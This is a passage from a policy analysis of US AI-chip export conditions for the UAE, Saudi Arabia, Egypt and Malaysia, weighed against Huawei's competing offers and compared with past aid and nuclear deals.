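G42's break with Huawei did not end American suspicion. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House China committee, was still calling for "verifiable guardrails" on deals with the UAE, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Just Security still mentioned G42's "reported ties to Huawei" that July.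 A company gains less from a concession that American officials cannot check, which may be why G42 later offered to let them monitor its data centres.

### Huawei's offer in 2025

In mid-2025, Huawei offered buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand of its older 910B chips as an alternative to American ones. By then the two countries had deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, and Huawei's offer to each buyer was less than 1% of that number. Potential customers in the UAE, including the state's AI university, showed no interest, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives.

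Saudi Arabia was more receptive to Huawei. One of Bloomberg's sources described the company's talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, as advanced, but no purchase has become public. A Saudi state-backed AI fund had said it would divest from China if the United States asked.

In October 2025 Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, gave American officials detailed guarantees in the hope of getting Nvidia chips, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). His promise covered only Humain and would not stop the Saudi Data and AI Authority from buying Huawei's Ascend chips. Saudi Arabia could therefore accept American terms for its large data centres and use Huawei for small projects.

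Both countries also do much other business with Chinese technology companies. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) counts dozens of agreements since 2018, including a Huawei project to develop AI that reads Arabic and smart-city work by Alibaba Cloud. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. Much of this work is in surveillance and city services, so the Gulf states would keep most of it if they gave up Huawei's AI chips.

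American approvals were slow throughout this period, so the period is a partial test of the view that delay sends buyers to China. In September 2025, four months after Trump announced the big Gulf deals, G42 still had no licence and was looking for suppliers other than Nvidia. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) names AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras (in which G42 owns a stake), all of them American companies.

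In October the Commerce Department approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. G42 responded by promoting its "gold-standard" security measures, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. This is evidence against the view as it applies to very large buyers. But six months is a fairly short delay, and Huawei had nothing comparable to sell them.

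### What Washington authorised in November 2025

The Commerce Department approved the first sales to G42 and Humain on November 19. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies may buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, but doesn't make clear whether that limit is for each company or for the two combined. Bloomberg journalist Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that it applies to each company. The word "equivalent" could also cover other chips, such as AMD's.

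The quantity was small compared with what the two companies wanted:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei's offers in mid-2025 | A few thousand Ascend 910Bs per buyer |
| Authorised for each company in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent |
| G42's earlier request | 100,000 a year |
| Limit under the US–UAE partnership | 500,000 a year |
| Humain's announced plan | 600,000 over three years |

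The figures for G42's request and Humain's plan come from Just Security, and the partnership's limit comes from TNW. Washington approved only a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year, which left it plenty to withhold if the company broke its promises.

The security and reporting requirements attached to the approvals may not have been final. The department said in its statement that its export control bureau "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance. Hawkins's sources would not describe the security conditions. Both companies agreed to go ahead on terms that are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how burdensome those terms are.

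Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived in December 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). Just Security reports that G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026. By the end of August, Humain was also serving customers with AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

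Humain then expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts of computing capacity in October. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that 50 of them are for an unnamed American customer. Just Security estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 GB300s, and the Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips. On these figures, the expansion would take about 30,000 to 40,000 chips, roughly the total authorised in November 2025.

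### G42 offers to let Washington watch

In February 2026 G42 announced that it would develop an "Assurance Compute Framework" to show American officials where its chips are and who is using them. The plan builds on a secure computing environment that G42 had developed under the guidance of both governments. That environment screens staff, restricts physical and remote access, logs activity and keeps the American chips separate from other systems. The framework would add:

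- **Location checks.** G42 would verify where the regulated chips are and that it still controls them.
- **A "common operating picture".** Officials would have a continuously updated view of how G42 has deployed the chips and whether their use is authorised.
- **Cryptographic tracking.** G42 would keep verifiable records of computing use, down to individual tokens.

Helberg told a congressional hearing on national security and commercial diplomacy that the framework was a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

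According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the framework would also help G42 provide assurances that its export approvals already required, so it was not entirely voluntary. Continuous tracking would replace periodic audits, which might suit both G42 and Washington.

It was also unfinished. Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build the common operating picture. American and Emirati officials met a month later and concluded only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" one, as Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports. At the same meeting, the United States promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

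G42 hopes other members of Pax Silica will copy the framework. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries, including the UAE, that cooperate on the AI supply chain. If its members adopted a common standard, a company that already met it would have an advantage in winning customers and further chip approvals. A buyer can therefore have commercial reasons to offer assurances before the US government demands them.

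The framework's purpose is security, and G42 did not offer to test models or report accidents. But the usage records kept under the framework would contain most of the information needed to enforce a rule requiring disclosure of large training runs. The framework covers only G42's own infrastructure, so an Emirati ministry could keep the United States from seeing sensitive work by running it elsewhere.

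### Licence-free chips until April 2027

According to Just Security, the July 2026 licence exemption freed G42 from the security conditions on its earlier licences, including limits on remote access from China. G42 had made a series of concessions, and Washington responded by dropping formal conditions it could have kept.

The UAE now belongs to an export group made up mainly of NATO members and other close allies. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control agreements. The Commerce Department also said in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the Emirati investment fund.

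At least one of the lost conditions has probably returned. The July rule did not exempt G42 from licence requirements that depend on how a buyer uses the chips. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies as a restriction of this kind, so G42 would probably need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

G42 must also become an American company by April 2027 or seek a new approval. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks.

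Selling G42 to American owners would be a much greater concession than removing Huawei equipment, because the UAE would give up control of its leading AI company. A sale could also make safety obligations easier to impose, since the US government could regulate G42 more directly, much as it obtained testing and reporting commitments from Anthropic in June without negotiating with another government.

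Saudi Arabia did not receive the same exemption, and Humain still needs licences. Humain nevertheless bought more from Nvidia in October, after Washington had given a neighbouring rival much better terms. This suggests that resentment of American conditions is not driving Saudi Arabia towards Huawei, though the kingdom may simply be hoping for an exemption of its own.

### Why the Gulf states accepted

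In publicly known cases, both states accepted security conditions and demands to side against China when they wanted scarce AI chips. The UAE refused when the terms also restricted how it could use a weapon. The scarcity of chips is an obvious explanation for the difference, but not the only one.

Emirati investment may have mattered as much as other conditions in securing American chips. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing it to deliver on that pledge. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) welcomed the November approvals and then listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chip factories. If the UAE was partly paying for access with investment, Washington may have had less reason to press for other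 conditions.

The UAE also depends on the United States for its defence, especially since Iranian missiles and drones began hitting Gulf data centres in 2026. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The UAE might therefore accept American terms on AI even if it had a good Chinese offer.

Critics suspect corruption. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme, counting at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Corruption might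 explain why Washington asked for so little in July 2026, but it would not explain why G42 gave up Huawei.

The timing helps distinguish these explanations. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in April 2024. The $1.4 trillion pledge, the cryptocurrency deal and the Iranian attacks all came later. The UAE's defence ties with the United States are older, but they did not stop it from suspending the F-35 talks in 2021. By 2023 G42 needed chips that only American companies could supply in large numbers, so scarcity is the best explanation for its first concession. The later concessions are harder to explain because by then the UAE also had the other reasons to cooperate.

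Neither country is known to have faced a safety obligation, and how each would respond would probably depend on what the obligation covered. G42 already accepts reporting requirements, and a duty to report serious AI accidents would add to its compliance staff's existing work. An American veto over which models the Emirati armed forces may run would be much closer to the restrictions on the F-35, and the UAE might refuse it even without a good Chinese alternative.

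## Egypt and Malaysia weigh Huawei chips in 2026

The Gulf states wanted far more chips than Huawei could sell them. Egypt and Malaysia want smaller systems for their own governments. Huawei could plausibly supply these, so the two countries come closer than any other known buyer to having a real choice between American and Chinese chips. Neither had announced a decision by early December 2026. Most public information about both cases comes from Bloomberg reports that rely on anonymous sources, though Bloomberg's journalists also saw documents from the Egyptian bid.

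### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt invited companies to bid for government AI data centres, and Huawei answered with a 102-page proposal. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report that revealed the proposal on August 26. Huawei would supply 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. It promised to finish within twelve months. Together, the chips have roughly the computing power of 1,000 H100s.

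Egypt would use the system for military, surveillance and other government work, according to Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*. Huawei's partner in the bid, the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek, would provide software to identify people and vehicles using national databases. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) reports that some of the proposal's video examples carry the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. Egypt would therefore be buying surveillance software along with the chips, and would have to find that software elsewhere if it chose a rival that offered only chips.

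Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without a confirmed sale. In 2025 it offered foreign buyers only its second-best model, but Stan reports that it is offering Egypt the 950DT, which ranks above the 910C. Buying 2,008 of them would cost about $74 million at September's Chinese price of $37,000 each. Neither Huawei nor Egypt has published the price of the bid.

Financing may matter as much to Egypt as the conditions attached to a deal. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, by an analyst who sells advice on such purchases, argues that financing will decide the tender. Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad and has doubled its currency swap line with China. According to the article, Egypt could pay Huawei in a currency that is easier to obtain than dollars. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal estimate, which Huawei disputes,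 that Chinese state banks made over $30 billion in credit available to Huawei's customers. If financing decides the tender, an American loan might win it, but lighter American conditions would not.

### What Washington offered

After learning of Huawei's bid, the State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to compete with it. No formal American bid is publicly known, though Lee calls this a rival offer, and by late August none of the three companies had confirmed that it would take part. A State Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that the United States wanted AI partnerships that "respect sovereignty and expand capabilities", according to Channel Insider. That pitch will make it awkward for the United States to ask for inspections of Egyptian data centres.

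American AI diplomacy in the region had previously concentrated on Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so the Huawei bid brought Egypt attention and perhaps a better commercial offer, but apparently not easier legal terms. AI chip exports to Egypt have needed American approval since 2023, and still did under the rules of November 2026. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, contrasts this with the UAE, which negotiated its way into the same export group as America's close allies. Bloomberg could not establish whether American officials had used the licence requirement to pressure Cairo.

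Neither side is known to have proposed limits on what Egypt does with the system. theCUBE Research describes the American effort as offering a different supplier for population surveillance rather than an alternative to surveillance. A ban on using American chips for surveillance would be a human rights condition rather than a safety obligation, and it would probably lose the sale, because surveillance is one of the main reasons for the purchase. A duty to disclose training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would place almost no burden on Egypt, because its 1,408 training chips would need more than eleven years to complete one.

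### The billion-dollar Nvidia centre

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on September 1 for his first visit in ten years. In a joint statement the next day, he and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi named data centres and semiconductors as areas for cooperation, according to Financial News' *U.S.-China Showdown Over Egypt Data Center* (2026). After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met American data-centre developers. On September 8, three companies agreed to build a $1 billion data centre in Egypt using Nvidia chips, with a planned capacity of 200 megawatts.

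The Nvidia centre appears to be a separate project from Huawei's bid, so it is better evidence of Nvidia's commercial strength than of a decision against Huawei. Lee, however, presents it as a victory for Washington over Beijing. The three companies involved are Vodafone Business, the African data-centre company Cassava Technologies and the Egyptian firm Elsewedy Electric. None of them is American or among those the State Department approached. According to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025), Cassava was planning to install Nvidia chips in Egypt by March 2025. That was seventeen months before Huawei's bid became public. Bloomberg's report on the new centre, carried in Dutch as Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026) ("Egypt takes step towards first AI data centre with Nvidia"), mentioned the Huawei bid as background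 but did not say that the centre had replaced it.

| | Huawei's bid | Nvidia centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Egyptian military, police and other state bodies | Companies and government bodies that rent computing power |
| First stage | 2,008 Ascend chips | 20 megawatts |
| Schedule | Twelve months | Three years for the first stage |
| Cost | Not public | $200 million in foreign investment at first, $1 billion in total at full size |
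| Known progress | No winner announced | Agreement signed |

tech.africa's *Egypt's first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn* gives the cost of the Nvidia centre, which looks low for a site full of AI chips. If 100 megawatts can hold 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, as estimated earlier, a 200-megawatt site could hold 70,000. At $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost $2.8 billion. The partners may have left the chips out of their figure, or may plan to use much of the space for ordinary servers.

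The centre could still take work from Huawei. MENA Startup Digest's *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Country’s First AI Factory* says that Egyptian government bodies will be able to rent Nvidia chips from the partners and that all the data will stay in the country. That might suit a tax office, but the armed forces and the police probably want their own machines.

The Egyptian data centre may also arrive late. Cassava promised Nvidia chips in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing them only in March 2026, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). Williams found no reported construction milestones or customers in Egypt by November 7. The project also needs American export licences for its chips, so Washington could attach conditions.

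Egypt has continued to attract American companies while the tender remains open. Whitehead's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (2026) reports that in September the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) reports a data centre plan by the American company Aedan Looking Glass and a Saudi-backed property developer. No award or cancellation of the Huawei tender is publicly known.

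### The warning against using Ascend chips

Whoever buys from Huawei also takes a legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules. It may seem odd that American law would reach an Egyptian ministry buying Chinese chips from a Chinese company. The argument depends on how Huawei had the chips designed and made:

1. American export rules cover some foreign products that companies design with American software or make with American equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use such equipment.
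2. Huawei has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of restricted companies, since 2019. Anyone who makes a chip of this kind for Huawei needs an American licence.
3. If the manufacturer had no licence, it broke the rules when it made the chip or delivered it to Huawei.
4. A rule called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service a product if they know that such a violation has taken place. After a public warning, a buyer can hardly claim ignorance.

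*The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) reports that when the department dropped the words "anywhere in the world", it said it was only alerting industry to the risks. General Prohibition 10 applies to a product wherever it goes, so the edit made less difference than it might seem.

No government has yet tested the warning by openly ignoring it (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The department singled out the 910C, and its case against that chip is probably the easiest to prove, because TSMC made many of the dies before Washington cut off the supply. China's SMIC makes most of the dies for the newer 950, but SMIC also uses American equipment, so the same argument could cover the chips Huawei has offered Egypt.

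The United States is unlikely to prosecute an Egyptian minister, but it could more easily fine a state-linked company or stop it from buying American technology. Banks and contractors with American business might refuse to work on the project even if Washington never punished anyone. The buyer would also find it hard to switch suppliers later. theCUBE Research argues that General Prohibition 10 turns leaving Huawei from a commercial problem into a legal one. The rule covers selling a product as well as using it, so an operator could not safely recover its money by reselling the chips.

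In the earlier example of a small cluster, the American package was worth 10 to a ministry and the Chinese one 8, so the ministry would tolerate conditions with a burden of up to 2. Suppose the ministry sees a 10% chance of an American penalty of 20 for choosing the Chinese package. That package is then worth 6, and the ministry would tolerate a burden of up to 4. A credible warning could therefore give Washington more room for safety obligations in small deals, where it has the least.

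Beijing has tried to offset the American warning. In the same month it threatened legal action against "any organization or individual" that helped carry out the American measures, Lim reports. A company that cancels a Huawei order because of the warning could face legal action in China instead. The warning is also a demand to side against China, and a government that resents it may be less willing to accept other American requests.

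### Malaysia's retreat in 2025

The week after the warning, Malaysia became the first government to announce a plan that conflicted with it. On May 19, 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching said a national AI system would run on Ascend chips and adapt models such as DeepSeek's for local use. The plan was to install 3,000 Ascend servers by 2026, according to Malay Mail (2025). The next day, David Sacks cited the announcement as proof that Washington had been right to drop the diffusion rule, saying the change had come "just in time".

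Teo's office soon retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports. The timing suggests that American pressure worked, but the project may not yet have existed when Teo announced it. Huawei told Lim that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the plan would have needed 24,000 of them, and Huawei was then offering foreign buyers only a few thousand.

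### Malaysia's second look in 2026

By September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei chips again. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards them for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give it more control over national data. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Malaysia was considering the 910C, the chip Washington had singled out.

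One person familiar with the government's discussions said the government saw the decision as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* ("Malaysia considers Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning"). A government about to ignore an American warning would also want Washington to hear this.

Malaysia's order could be several times larger than Egypt's. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, notes that the number of chips is unclear. If Malaysia spent half the budget on 910Cs at $16,000 each, it could buy about 15,000, or 3.6% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could supply that many if Beijing wanted it to. But the 910C uses foreign memory from a stockpile that is running out, so Malaysia might have to use a different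 chip if it expands the system later.

Malaysia had not announced a supplier by early December. American chips had meanwhile become harder for it to buy, because Telekom Malaysia would now need a licence for leading Nvidia chips. If Malaysia chooses Huawei, supporters of easier terms will probably blame the new requirement, although the government was already leaning towards Huawei. Outsiders would learn more if Malaysia bought from Nvidia, because it would have accepted stricter American terms with a Chinese offer available.

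### South Korea and Latin America

Huawei promoted the 950 series at an event in South Korea in 2025. The head of its Latin American cloud business has said it is studying whether to use the chips there. No large sale is known in either place.

South Korea was one of the eighteen close allies that could buy American chips almost freely even under the diffusion rule, so American conditions would be an unlikely reason for a Korean company to choose Huawei's Ascend chips. In Latin America, Brazil has needed a licence for leading American chips since November, while most of its neighbours have not. Huawei Cloud has regions in Brazil, Mexico and Chile, so its sales there could eventually show whether the licence requirement affects demand.

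### How the three views fare

Safety obligations are not known to have influenced either country. Malaysia has cited commercial considerations and control over its data. Egypt has not explained its interest in Huawei, but Mohamed Azzam, a technology management specialist, told Alhurra that Huawei's chips were cheaper and might be easier to get.

There is no sign that Washington refused or delayed Egyptian orders before Egypt considered Huawei. theCUBE Research says the licence requirement there had not been much of a barrier, because American companies were selling so little. Strict American conditions better explain Malaysia's 2025 plan, which officials must have prepared while the country still faced possible caps on chip imports under the diffusion rule. But the government returned to Huawei sixteen months after Washington dropped the caps, when Malaysian companies could buy American chips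 without a licence. It may have feared new restrictions, because American officials already suspected that chips in Malaysian data centres were serving Chinese companies.

If China's chip shortage gives Washington room to ask for more, as one view holds, Huawei should compete for small orders and leave the large ones to Nvidia, and small buyers should bargain well. Egypt fits both predictions. Huawei bid to supply about 2,000 chips there, while the developers of a much larger data centre chose Nvidia, and Egypt got Washington to work on an offer it had not planned to make. But Washington was trying to improve the American package rather than asking for more, so it would have been a bad time to add a safety obligation that Egypt found burdensome. Huawei is also not known to have delivered Ascend chips to any foreign government, so even small buyers cannot be sure it is a real alternative.

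Hedging best explains Malaysia's behaviour, because the government wanted Huawei chips both when American terms were strict and when they were loose. Fear of a cut-off is a less likely motive, since the government's first plan for Huawei chips came a year before the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

Egypt's behaviour also looks like hedging, but any buyer might collect offers from both sides to get a lower price. The outcome of the tender should help show which Egypt is doing. If it buys from Huawei while private developers go ahead with Nvidia, it will have two suppliers, as a hedging state would want. If it drops Huawei as soon as the Americans improve their offer, it was probably using the Chinese bid to bargain.

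## What rival suppliers did to conditions in aid, nuclear, drone and telecom deals

Egypt and Malaysia have yet to choose between American and Chinese chips, but governments have been making similar choices for decades about loans, nuclear reactors, armed drones and phone networks. In each market the United States or its allies set conditions, and a rival supplier asked for less. None of the conditions concerned AI safety, but the cases can still show when competition weakens conditions and when it doesn't.

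The relevance of these aid, nuclear, drone and telecom deals to AI chips depends mainly on how much the rival could supply, how good its product was, whether buyers could use both suppliers, and whether the suppliers had agreed on common terms.

### Chinese aid and World Bank conditions

The World Bank often lends to poor countries on condition that they carry out reforms, such as privatising state companies or fighting corruption. Its African projects averaged 6.5 conditions each in 1980, 36.5 in 1988 and 7.6 in 2013. China, which became a major donor in Africa after 2000, rarely asks for reforms.

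Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested whether the World Bank attaches fewer conditions when a borrower also receives Chinese aid. He compared the average number of conditions per project in 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 with the aid each country had received from China and other donors the year before. His regression accounts for differences in debt, income and political system, and for changes that affected every borrower in the same year. The figures for Chinese aid start only in 2000 and come from media reports, because China does not publish its own.

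Countries that received more Chinese aid got World Bank loans with about 15% fewer conditions, or three fewer on a loan with 20. That is probably the difference when Chinese aid is about 2.7 times as large, because the study's model uses the logarithm of aid. The abstract instead refers to a percentage-point increase in aid.

The result is fairly fragile. It disappeared in one version of the model that covered only China and used fewer control variables, and for countries that received average amounts of aid from both China and Kuwait. Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain better, but Chinese aid made a difference only in low-income countries. He had to give every condition the same weight, so he couldn't tell whether the Bank was dropping important reforms or minor ones.

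His data leave out Angola, probably the best-known case of a borrower that turned to China. Just before Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) planned to help pay for reconstruction if the country opened its markets, made its finances more transparent and stopped taking short-term loans backed by oil. China offered $2 billion backed by oil, and Angola refused the reform programme. A study that counts the conditions on loans will miss a government that stops borrowing from the lenders that set them.

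The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, scaled back a Chinese deal to stay eligible for debt relief. The $9.2 billion deal, negotiated in 2008, would have given Chinese companies mining rights in return for infrastructure. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale relief on its debts to Western lenders, which China could not cancel, so the government cut the loan to $3 billion and withdrew the mines as collateral.

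Other researchers disagree about whether Chinese aid generally weakens loan conditions. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* reports that Clark and Dolan found Chinese aid had no effect on how strict World Bank conditions were. McLean argues that the threat to switch lenders has to be credible, and that borrowers save it for the conditions they most dislike. She finds that governments that receive more Chinese aid and share China's foreign policy positions accept fewer conditions overall, including fewer on courts and government transparency. An authoritarian ruler has more reason to resist those reforms, which could remove him from power, than a condition on energy efficiency that only costs money.

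Competition can also weaken a condition after the borrower has signed. McLean, citing a 2022 study by Watkins, says that access to Chinese aid reduces governments' incentive to comply with Western donors' conditions. Compliance was a problem even before China became a large donor. Hernandez cites a 2003 study of about 200 World Bank reform programmes, which found that the Bank paid out the money whether or not borrowers carried out the reforms. Safety obligations would have little effect if Washington likewise shipped chips whether or not buyers met them.

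China was a much stronger competitor in African aid than it is in AI chips. Even on a narrow definition of aid, it gave almost $1.5 billion a year between 2000 and 2012, about a third of the World Bank's average yearly lending there since 1980. Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Aid money is also worth the same whether it comes from Beijing or Washington, and a government can easily take both. Even so, the best evidence for an effect shows a modest reduction in the number of conditions. The alternative may also be temporary, since *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* observes that countries that borrow from China eventually return to the IMF.

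After 2000, countries that received more British or French aid faced more World Bank conditions, not fewer. Hernandez takes this as a hint that these donors were coordinating with the Bank.

### What changed after the Cold War

The Soviet Union was an earlier rival donor in Africa. One study had found that aid slightly improved democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Dunning (2004) reanalysed that study in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* and found the improvement only in the years after the Cold War. He argues that Western governments wanted allies against the Soviet Union during the Cold War, so African rulers had little reason to believe they would lose Western aid if they refused to hold elections.

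McLean puts more weight on the borrowers, who lost a source of aid when the Soviet Union collapsed. Both changes happened at once, along with much else in African politics, so one cannot tell from the timing which mattered more. Hernandez cites a finding that when borrowers broke their conditions, the World Bank reduced payments only to those that were not political allies of the United States. This finding favours Dunning's explanation.

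If aid conditions worked after the Cold War because borrowers had nowhere else to go, China's chip shortage should help Washington enforce its conditions on AI chips today. The shortage will help much less if aid conditions worked because donors no longer needed allies. An administration that sees AI as a race against China may be unwilling to punish a partner for breaking a safety obligation, even if Huawei could not supply that partner.

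### The nuclear gold standard

Nuclear conditions are closer to AI safety obligations than aid conditions are, because they aim to prevent a technology from causing catastrophic harm. The most sensitive steps are enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need less than 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

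A country that wants major nuclear exports from the United States must sign a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The law sets nine requirements, including international inspections and American consent before the country enriches material obtained under the agreement. American governments have often asked for two further commitments: the "gold standard", a promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for undeclared nuclear work.

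In 2009 the UAE accepted American bans on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, but it gave up little. It had already announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium at home, and it secured the right to reopen the terms if a neighbour got better ones. That December it ordered its reactors from South Korea, but their design used American technology, so buying from another supplier did not free it from American rules.

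Only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, and it sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that state-owned suppliers were seeking Saudi business without asking for the gold standard. It recommended that Washington settle for a standard agreement, under which the United States could still veto many forms of enrichment.

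The Trump administration went further than that. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) sets out the terms that the two governments signed in July:

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Possible up to 5% after a two-year joint study, and up to 20% after another |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required |
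| Extra inspections | Across the country | Only at sites that the agreement covers |
| Choice of supplier | Open | "Qualified suppliers", probably mostly American |

Enrichment would still need written American agreement after the first study. Two side letters remain confidential, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Saudi Arabia could enrich without American help after ten years if the study recommends against an American-built plant. The agreement went to Congress on August 24. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to come into force in December, though the new Congress could still make it hard to carry out. President Trump also says the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, and so recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition.

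### Whether Russia and China caused the concession

The administration justified the agreement partly as a way to draw Saudi Arabia away from Russian and Chinese suppliers and towards American ones. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that there is no public evidence that Russia or China offered Saudi Arabia uranium enrichment. Russia has a commercial reason not to offer it, because its state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor.

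This criticism is only partly right. Saudi Arabia needed a supplier that would sell it a reactor without making it renounce enrichment, not one that would offer it an enrichment plant, and Russia and China were both plausible candidates. Their competition can therefore explain why Washington dropped the gold standard, but not why Washington also opened a path to enrichment with American technology, which no rival is known to have matched.

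The administration's wish to win the business probably explains more. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers" on its reactors and fuel, and Menton describes the deal as a way to bring the American nuclear industry money and experience in exporting reactors. The sale may still not happen. The Bush administration made similar promises about its 2008 agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since.

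The nine legal requirements survived because dropping any of them would have required Congress to vote for the agreement. The gold standard was only a policy. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 allowed the president to proceed without the Additional Protocol if he sent Congress a report explaining why, which he did. If Congress wrote an AI safety obligation into law, it would probably last longer under commercial pressure than one that officials could waive.

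The Saudi terms may also spread, since the UAE can now ask to reopen its own agreement. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* raises the question of how Washington could dissuade Russia or China from adding enrichment plants to their bids once it had supported one itself. If they did add them, the American concession would have prompted the rival offers it was meant to counter.

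Russia is a far stronger competitor in nuclear power than China is in AI chips. Wired-Gov's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* notes that Russia dominates much of the world market for enrichment and reactor construction. Russian reactors do the same job as American ones, whereas Huawei's chips are years behind Nvidia's. Mixing suppliers is harder for nuclear power than for chips, because a reactor ties its owner to one design for decades and few countries buy many reactors. Chip buyers can change supplier every few years or split their orders from the start.

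### When nuclear suppliers agreed

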